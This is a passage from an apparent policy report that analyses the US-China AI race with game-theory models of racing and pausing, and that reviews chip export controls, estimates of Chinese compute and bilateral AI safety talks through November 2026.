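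In that lower range the leader could pay the laggard to stop. At *C* = 2.7 the laggard expects about 0.22 from racing against a paused leader and 0.2 from a joint pause. The leader expects about 0.30 if the laggard races and 0.8 if both pause. If the leader promised the laggard a tenth of the total prize (0.1) for pausing, the laggard would get 0.3 and the leader would keep 0.7. Both would gain, provided the laggard believed that a state with superintelligence would keep its promise.

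China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that it does not yet appear bent on doing so. Its leaders may fear losing control, think the winner's advantage would be small, or not take the idea of superintelligence seriously. Fear of losing control would make a joint pause fairly stable. The other two reasons could disappear quickly if an American breakthrough convinced Beijing that superintelligence was a serious possibility and would give the winner a large advantage.

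### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

In the examples above, states become more careful as *C* rises. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion for a race already under way. In that race, two states are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each must decide whether to deploy it first or let the other do so.

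Suppose AGI is worth 10 to whichever of two states deploys it first and nothing to the other, deployment costs 1, and it goes safely 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, a catastrophe follows and each state loses 50. The first to deploy expects 8 − 10 − 1 = −3. The other expects −10, because it suffers the same catastrophe and has no chance of gaining the 10. So each would rather deploy first, even though it expects a loss. If each state lost 500 instead, the figures would be −93 and −100. Deploying first would still be better by 7, because a state's expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys first.

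Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prize values in which states deploy at an expected loss. In this example, the range is 1.25 to 13.75, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A state is under more pressure to deploy first if it believes it is safer than its rival. If it thinks it would deploy safely 80 percent of the time and its rival only 70 percent, going first seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is a stronger reason to hurry the worse the catastrophe would be.

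The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys anyway at the same risk, so waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that pausing reduces the risk. In their example with equal states, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12 percent to zero if the rival also pauses, but only from 15 to 12 percent if the rival races. Because pausing still lowers the risk when the rival races, a very large *C* can make a state pause even then. Without that reduction, no value of *C* would be large enough.

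In a model from RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. They studied the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. Tan therefore says that both accounts could be right at different times. If so, states have a better chance of agreeing to restraint before either is close to winning.

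Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, but no court can impose liability on the United States or China. The other is to guarantee half the prize to whichever state comes second, so that neither gains anything by being first.

Evolutionary race models describe how developers learn instead of assuming that they are perfectly rational. Developers in these models typically copy whichever strategy has worked well for others. *To regulate or not* (2019) compares short and long races in which careful developers pay an extra cost at each step and move more slowly than careless ones. Only the careless developer bears the risk. This fits a product whose failure ruins only its maker, but it leaves out the shared catastrophe that Tan's result depends on.

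### When the choice repeats

Governments can also change course during a race, so a state that cheats on an agreement may pay for it later. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proved a simple condition for cooperation to last. In each period, every player cooperates unless someone has set off an alarm by cheating. After an alarm, all of them stop cooperating for good. This arrangement holds if, for every player,

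(1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*.

Here *G* is what a player gains by cheating once, and *v* is how much better off it is in each period of cooperation than in a period when everyone cheats. The probability that others detect the cheating is ψ. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period.

With δ = 0.9, all future periods together are worth 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times one period. If *v* = 1, a cheat who is caught loses 9. If *G* = 2, cheating brings no net gain as long as 9ψ is at least 2, so the chance of detection, ψ, must be at least about 22 percent. Two rivals could therefore sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma even if inspectors missed most violations.

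The required detection rate rises quickly as δ falls. At δ = 0.7 the others would have to catch cheating 86 percent of the time, and below two thirds even certain detection would not be enough. A government might have a low δ because its leaders face an election or because it expects the race to end soon. If there is a 40 percent chance each year that one side wins outright, δ over a year can't be above 0.6, because there may be no next year in which to punish a cheat. The threat of punishment would therefore be weaker near the end of the race, and *G* would probably be higher, since cheating then could decide the outcome.

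Dasdan also assumes no false alarms. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 5 percent of years, the chance of getting through ten years without a false alarm would be only 60 percent, and a single one would end the agreement for good. Real states would need a milder response to a first alarm, such as demanding another inspection, but this would give a state that was cheating more time.

### Seeing a rival slow down

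Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the repeated game depends on that information. Economists have since studied races in which each side can watch the other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Instead of racing, the firms can *pace*, or move only as fast as safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

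Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant once AI is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 1, pacing remains stable but an endless race does not. Roussel and colleagues found the same order of outcomes for equal states, from a very different starting point.

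Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If it moved at 90 percent of racing speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that paced would give up much less growth. Rivals therefore have another reason to fund safety research together, besides its direct effect on AI safety.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm that delays releasing its newest system can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh found that when risk is high, pacing survives any such delay. When risk is moderate, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and when risk is low, it fails however short the delay is.

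*Racing to Ruin* deals with firms that can stop but not restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop at a point where the risk outweighs the profit from continuing. If each is slow to detect the other's stop, there is also a stable outcome in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh add that quick detection can encourage free-riding, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore keep the firms from stopping early, and they do so again only if monitoring improves further.

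These results are consistent with those of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams learn how strong a rival is and then make one final choice. When rivals can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets each reward the other's restraint. Knowing quickly that a rival has slowed down or sped up would help most. Without an agreement, a precise ranking of the two sides' best systems might only show that the race is close.

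### Which assumptions matter most

The results depend heavily on how much extra risk racing creates. The table repeats the example with equal states and changes only the chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe if a racer wins | Each races whatever the other does | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | *C* below 6.5 | *C* above 27.5 |
| 15% | *C* below 1.5 | *C* above 7.5 |
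| 30% | *C* below 0.25 | *C* above 2.5 |

A government that believes the first row could rationally race, while one that believes the last row would stop. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of experts. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. But these surveys cover how dangerous AI is overall, and the choice in the game depends on the difference in risk between racing and pausing, which nobody has measured.

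A pause is also unlikely to be perfectly safe, and pausing is worth less if much of the danger remains. If a state that paused still caused a catastrophe in 5 percent of the cases where it won, the thresholds for equal states would rise from 1.5 and 7.5 to about 2.6 and 11.8.

The cost *C* cannot be measured the way a stock of chips can, because it depends on how much a government's leaders value survival compared with victory. Roussel and colleagues argue that the value leaders give it is rising, and cite public polls, open letters from scientists, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence is from 2025 or earlier. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That statement and Bessent's warning the same month about China pulling ahead suggest that the US government puts *W* close to 1 and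 *C* fairly low.

Specialists also disagree about *W*. Some whom Rendall and colleagues cite think superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines, which would make the winner's advantage enormous. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such an attack, and others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives much advantage. If they are right, winning is worth less and restraint is easier.

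The capability gap is easier to estimate, since outsiders can count chips and compare published systems. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead, or about to fall behind.

Rivals could estimate ψ by experiment, for example by hiding some chips from their own inspectors and recording how often the inspectors find them, but there is no similar test for δ. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single player, but they note that an American president plays a separate game at home, with an election every four years. A pause whose benefits arrive after the next election may be good for the country but unattractive to the president who has to agree to it.

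## Whether control over chips brings a rival to cooperate

The United States and its allies control the supply of the best AI chips, so they would not have to rely on trust alone to get a rival such as China to hold back on AI. They could sell it chips if it accepts safety commitments and stop selling if it breaks them. But a state that fears a cut-off may build its own chips, retaliate by withholding something its supplier needs, and treat any request for safety as an excuse to slow it down.

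### When a threat to withhold chips works

Suppose state B buys chips from state A that are worth 10 a year to it, and A asks B to run safety tests that would cost B 2 a year. If B would lose the chips 90 percent of the time after refusing but only 10 percent of the time after agreeing, then agreeing saves it 0.8 × 10 = 8, and it should agree. If A would probably cut the supply anyway, say 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 80 percent after an agreement, agreeing saves only 1 and B should refuse. In general, B agrees when

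(*r* − *a*)*L* > *K*.

Here *r* is the chance that B loses the chips after refusing, *a* is the chance that it loses them after agreeing, *L* is its loss from a cut-off, and *K* is what it gives up by making the commitment.

A therefore has to threaten to withhold chips if B is careless and promise to sell them if B is careful, and B has to believe both. B will doubt the threat if A wants the income from chip sales whatever B does, and the promise if A would rather weaken B than trade with it. Both are believable only if A prefers selling when B is careful and withholding when B is careless. An American government that sees China's progress as the danger, however careful Chinese developers are, does not have those preferences.

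*L* also depends on what B can get elsewhere. If smuggling and rented computers replaced half the lost chips, *L* would fall from 10 to about 5.

### Chips and minerals, 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits depended on a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower data exchange, the A800 and H800, until the department restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia next designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones. The table uses estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

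| Period | Main chips Nvidia sold legally to China | Compute, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 A100s | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | 1.5 million H20s | 224,000 |

China bought about two and a half times as much compute in the first year of controls as in the two years before them. It might have bought more without them, because demand for AI was growing fast, but the first controls left it with a good supply. They also included no offer to restore sales if Chinese developers adopted safety measures. In the formula above, *r* and *a* were equal, so the controls gave China no reason to make a commitment.

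China responded by spending more on its own chip industry, which it had subsidised since well before 2022. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

China also restricted exports of minerals. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The United States restricted exports of the H20 chip that same month.

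The two governments then bargained over these restrictions. In July 2025 the United States allowed H20 sales again, and its commerce secretary linked the decision to renewed supplies of Chinese magnets. China made no commitment on AI safety in exchange. It then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), probably to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers. This is a problem for any plan that uses chips as a reward, because a government that wants independence from its supplier may refuse them.

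The pattern repeated that autumn. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China said it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths. At the end of the month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

Mutual dependence led the United States and China to cooperate, but only on maintaining trade in chips and minerals. The United States loosened its chip controls to regain access to magnets, so it could not use the same concession to obtain safety tests.

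### The H200 and rented chips

The United States had presumed that it would refuse export licences for the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, but in January 2026 it began to consider them case by case. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) required exporters to certify that American customers would not have to wait for chips. Exporters could ship to China no more than half the amount they sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen their customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export.

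The laboratory tests measure the chips' speed. The conditions listed in the rule's preamble exclude military and other prohibited users but do not otherwise address what Chinese developers do with the chips, such as whether they test their models for dangerous abilities. The preamble also refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". This wording gives some support to China's complaint that the controls are meant to hold it back, and it would give Chinese officials reason to distrust a later request for safety tests.

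Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, a Techzine article that draws on Financial Times reporting, describes a steady increase in training abroad after the H20 restriction of April 2025.

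#### The rule of November 2026

The United States restricted this rental market in November 2026. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated November 15 and gives no start date. The bureau filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Associated Press had reported that it took effect immediately.

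An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers data centres that serve companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

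The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Singapore is covered even though it belongs to the American coalition and the control is meant for China. The State Department lists it as having signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology only a day before the rule was filed.

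The announcement describes the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions. It contains no request for a safety commitment from Chinese companies and no offer to relax the rule in return for one.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that unjustifiably suppressed Chinese high-tech industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Their earlier meetings that year had extended the trade truce to January 10, 2027, and produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal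 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The two governments discussed safety and chips in the same months, but did not publicly make one issue conditional on the other.

The American government was also divided over enforcement. Treasury Secretary Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Tang's (2026) Associated Press report, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If the United States hesitates to enforce its controls because it values good relations, China has less reason to believe a threat to tighten them.

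### What the controls did to Chinese compute

ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies can use by adding up four sources. It considers each of its ranges 90 percent likely to contain the true figure.

| Source | Central estimate, in H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
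| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A colleague at ChinaTalk made a separate estimate based on the needs of China's AI models and got almost the same total. But both estimates are very uncertain, so the agreement may be partly luck.

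China's share looks much smaller if only legally owned chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the leading chips at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and finds that it has fallen over time. The controls have therefore probably left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have bought, although nobody can observe how much that would have been.

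Chip controls have also pushed demand into smuggling and renting, which give Chinese companies more than three times as much compute as legal purchases of foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on chips diverted from their legal buyers and the other on chips sold in China. For the first, it started with court cases and news reports of diverted chips, which cover nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by their likely sales to get about 700,000. Combining the two gives its central estimate of 660,000. The result depends heavily on the share of diversion that investigators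 detect, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The November rule could have a larger effect than the earlier ones because rented chips are China's largest source of compute. To keep renting 1.03 million H100 equivalents without a licence, Chinese companies would have to spread them across about 1,350 data centres, each just under the threshold. Some would probably turn to smugglers instead. That would be worse for safety, because the owner of a rented chip can see who is using it, while nobody outside China may know where a smuggled chip is.

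Carnegie's account suggests that the leading Chinese companies already train their best models on rented chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use such chips for large training runs, because the connection to China is too slow. That seems mistaken, since the fast connections that training needs are between the chips inside a data centre.

#### The effect on Chinese models

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. If model quality depended only on compute, the gap would probably be wider, because the rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China can use. If compute doubles every nine months, the rest of the world would have had China's present amount about two years ago. Chinese developers have presumably made up much of the difference by using more efficient methods and learning from American research and models.

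A shortage of compute still limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. David Feith, who supports strict controls, notes in a Hudson Institute analysis that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described such shortages. But a lead of months is shorter than the year or two that Aschenbrenner thought the United States would need to slow down for safety. The controls may have slowed Chinese AI without giving American developers enough time to be careful.

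### Whether expensive compute makes developers safer

Chip controls might affect safety even if nobody bargains over them, because they make compute scarcer and more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this effect. In the model, developers race to build a new AI system, and each divides the compute it buys between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

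If a developer spends *X*ₚ units of compute on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *BX*ₚᵝ and *s* = *AX*ₛᵅ ÷ *p*ᶿ.

Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so *s* = 4 means a 4 in 5 chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and *A* and *B* describe how productive the developer is. The exponent θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful.

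For two identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 1, and a price rise makes each developer cut its spending on safety and on performance to a quarter of what it was. Performance halves. The cut in safety spending alone would halve *s*, but a weaker system is easier to make safe. If θ = 2, the drop in performance multiplies *s* by 4, so *s* doubles overall, and a developer that had an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster now has 89 percent. If θ = 0.5, the drop in performance raises *s* too little to offset the cut in safety spending, and the chance falls to 74 percent.

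Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Expensive compute helps if extra power makes these models much harder to control, but it could do harm if safety mostly needs more experiments and testing.

#### One developer with cheaper compute

Export controls raise the price of compute for one side only, which gives the other an advantage. Jensen and colleagues found that when θ is fairly high, a modest discount for one developer makes a disaster more likely, because much of the extra compute goes into performance. A large enough discount has the opposite effect. The rival cannot compete at all, so the favoured developer no longer needs to race and can spend its cheap compute on safety. As the price it pays approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent.

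This gives some support to provision by the leader, but only if the lead is overwhelming. The result also assumes that a developer gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win. A company whose customers pay more for a better model, or an army that wants a better weapon, would keep investing in performance.

Favouring the more careful developer does not always help either. If one developer fears a disaster somewhat more than its rival does, giving the more fearful one a discount can make the rival cut corners to keep up, and the added risk can outweigh the careful developer's added safety. Giving the discount to the less careful developer sometimes works better. So even if American developers were somewhat more careful than Chinese ones, restricting China's chips would not necessarily make the world safer.

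Jensen and colleagues found these results by having a computer solve the model for many combinations of values, so they are patterns rather than proven results. The developers in the model cannot make their own chips, retaliate or leave the race. China has already made its own chips and retaliated, so the model is a better guide to the immediate effect of a price change than to what happens after several years of controls.

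### Trading access for safety

A discount is more useful if the developer loses it by being careless. In an earlier example, a company gained 2 by skipping a safety check on a new model. A compute discount worth 3 would not change this if the company got it either way. If the company got the discount only after doing the check, it would be 1 better off checking than skipping. Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on such contracts.

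Governments could make a similar exchange with each other. In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting safety standards. Members could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to export chips to them. A country would risk losing customers and suppliers if its rules were weak, and would know what it would get in return for meeting the standards.

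American export law has had two partial precedents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets vetted data centres abroad receive advanced chips under a standing authorisation. It is meant to encourage responsible use and keep chips from foreign adversaries. The United States could add safety tests to its conditions. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) went further, creating the Biden administration's worldwide tiers for chip access. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025 after protests from industry and American partners, and the November rule formally removed most of it, as Morrison Foerster explains. Countries might object less to certification by an organisation in which they had a vote.

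Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" ties the supply of chips to an agreement whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and stop non-members from undercutting them. Its model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology if they accepted limits on its use. The plan would need the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States, since any of them could weaken it by supplying a country that had broken the agreement.

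The benefits could include medicines, money or access to finished models. In the earlier game with two equal states, giving the loser of a safe race 0.3 of the prize greatly reduced how harmful a catastrophe had to be for both states to be willing to pause. Sharing benefits would also let the leader keep its chips. But if the benefits arrive only after one side has won, the loser has to trust the winner to share them when the winner no longer needs its cooperation.

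#### What the United States could offer China

These proposals are easier to apply to a country that wants a few thousand chips than to a rival. If the United States offered China enough chips to interest it, the United States could lose much of its lead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, studied possible sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's most advanced type of chip. It estimated that a cluster of B30As for training models would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's best chips. Chinese subsidies could easily cover the difference, and the sales would greatly reduce the American advantage in total compute.

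Selling chips also weakens the seller's position, because the seller cannot take them back if the buyer breaks its promise. A company that rents out computing power keeps the chips, can record how much each customer uses and can cut off a customer's access the same day. A safety agreement that allowed Chinese companies to rent chips would therefore be much easier to enforce than one that let them buy the same number.

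Chinese companies may not want such close supervision. Carnegie thinks they prefer data centres in other countries to those in America because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. A data centre in a third country that both governments trusted, perhaps Singapore or Malaysia, might be acceptable. The United States would first have to license the chips for it under the November rule.

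### Why the threat loses force

A threat to cut off chips loses force as the buyer finds substitutes. Suppose that in the first example B's own chips improve, so that a cut-off would hurt it 30 percent less each year. Agreeing to the tests saves B 8 in the first year, then 5.6, 3.9, 2.7 and 1.9. By the fifth year the saving is less than the 2 that the tests cost, so B refuses. If B expects A to demand more later, it has reason to develop substitutes faster, even at a high cost.

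The evidence on how quickly this is happening in China is mixed. Chinese firms have taken over much of their home market, where Nvidia's share had already fallen from the 95 percent it claimed before sanctions to 55 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. But Feith expects the gap in power between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen, from between five and eight times to as much as 17 times by 2027. American chips are therefore likely to remain valuable to China for several years.

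Chips could still lose their value as leverage sooner. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less compute, China might be able to build one with its own chips. Cutting off foreign chips would then hurt Chinese companies commercially without preventing the danger. A government that feared falling behind might also accept a large commercial loss rather than let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

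The United States also cannot threaten to withdraw what it no longer supplies. It has banned sales of its best chips to China, so its remaining leverage comes from weaker chips such as the H200, chipmaking equipment and parts, and rented compute. If the November rule ends most renting, the United States will have used up some of that leverage without asking for anything in return.

A restriction can become a bargaining tool if the government is willing to lift it. The Commerce Department could, for example, license a data centre to serve a Chinese company that submitted its models to agreed safety tests, and withdraw the licence if the company stopped. The offer would work only if China believed that passing the tests would keep the licence in place, and the changes in American policy on the H20, the H200 and rented chips since 2025 give it little reason to believe that.

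## What the United States and China have agreed, and whether it can be checked

The United States and China have discussed AI safety since 2023, but neither has publicly made access to chips depend on the outcome of those talks. So far they have promised to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents. If they promised to limit AI itself, each would need a way to check what the other was doing.

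### From Bletchley to Lima

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. They accepted no limits, deadlines or inspections. Two weeks later, in California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

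The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House (2024), officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and China sent people from five government bodies and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the United States wanted to manage specific security risks, while China seemed to treat the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate. A meeting that produced nothing specific could therefore still be a success for China.

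After the Geneva talks, Tarun Chhabra, a leader of the American delegation, said that China had rejected limits on the use of AI in its nuclear forces (The Washington Times, 2024). China had changed its public position by November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement committed the United States to nothing new, since Chhabra had already called human control long-standing American policy. It left China somewhat less free to keep its intentions vague. But the statement covers only the final decision. Either country could still let AI interpret radar signals and recommend a launch to a commander who has a few minutes to decide, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check whether it does. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration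 on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results of the talks up to then as modest.

### The September 2026 summit

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would use the talks to look for ways to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. Expectations were low, and in July the consultant Paul Triolo thought the first meeting might settle only a few basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

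The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) gives Bessent's favourable account of his meeting with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a statement by China's commerce ministry that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations. Trade officials had therefore taken over a subject that security officials and diplomats had handled in Geneva. They can more easily offer something in exchange for a safety commitment, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too.

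Xi then visited Washington. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on AI |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
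| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Warnings | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China kept using "AI". Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and wants every American document to use the new term, so the difference may be only branding. But it could matter if an ordinary model caused an accident and American officials argued that the safety channel covered only superintelligence.

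The AI commitments are vague compared with others from the same summit. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Anyone with customs records can check whether it did. The AI commitments contain no amounts, and the only date is for another meeting.

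### The Shenzhen meeting

It is unclear whether the dialogue Bessent had announced for Shenzhen took place as a separate meeting. The governments had still not announced a date a week after his speech of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting on November 19 does not mention a session. On November 24, a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026) still had a caption giving November as the planned date. Neither government is known to have published a list of participants or any results. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders' own conversation may have replaced the dialogue.

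In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' relationship as a whole. The same day, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The two positions are compatible as long as the countries only exchange information, but they would conflict if China asked for binding international rules.

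The most specific result concerned military AI. After returning from China, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

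Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but not military AI, so the evidence for this understanding comes from one side. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The word "major" is vague. A missile strike on a capital would surely count, but a swarm of drones that picks its own targets on a battlefield might not. Inspecting the drones would reveal little, because an army could demonstrate one that waits for human approval and remove that step with a software update the next day.

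### What the promises cost

None of these promises requires either country to delay a model, open a laboratory or give up a weapon. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes Bessent's dialogue as covering testing and incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development". The Bletchley Declaration and the dialogue require some time from officials. The military understanding could put a country at a disadvantage, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, but neither country has to change anything until they define its terms.

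The incident channel is the measure most likely to disadvantage a government soon. A government that uses it will have to admit that one of its companies lost control of a model, and may reveal what that model can do. If it stays silent and the other side finds out, the other side will trust it somewhat less. The channel is therefore a modest test of whether the two governments will accept a small loss for safety.

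### How an incident channel would work

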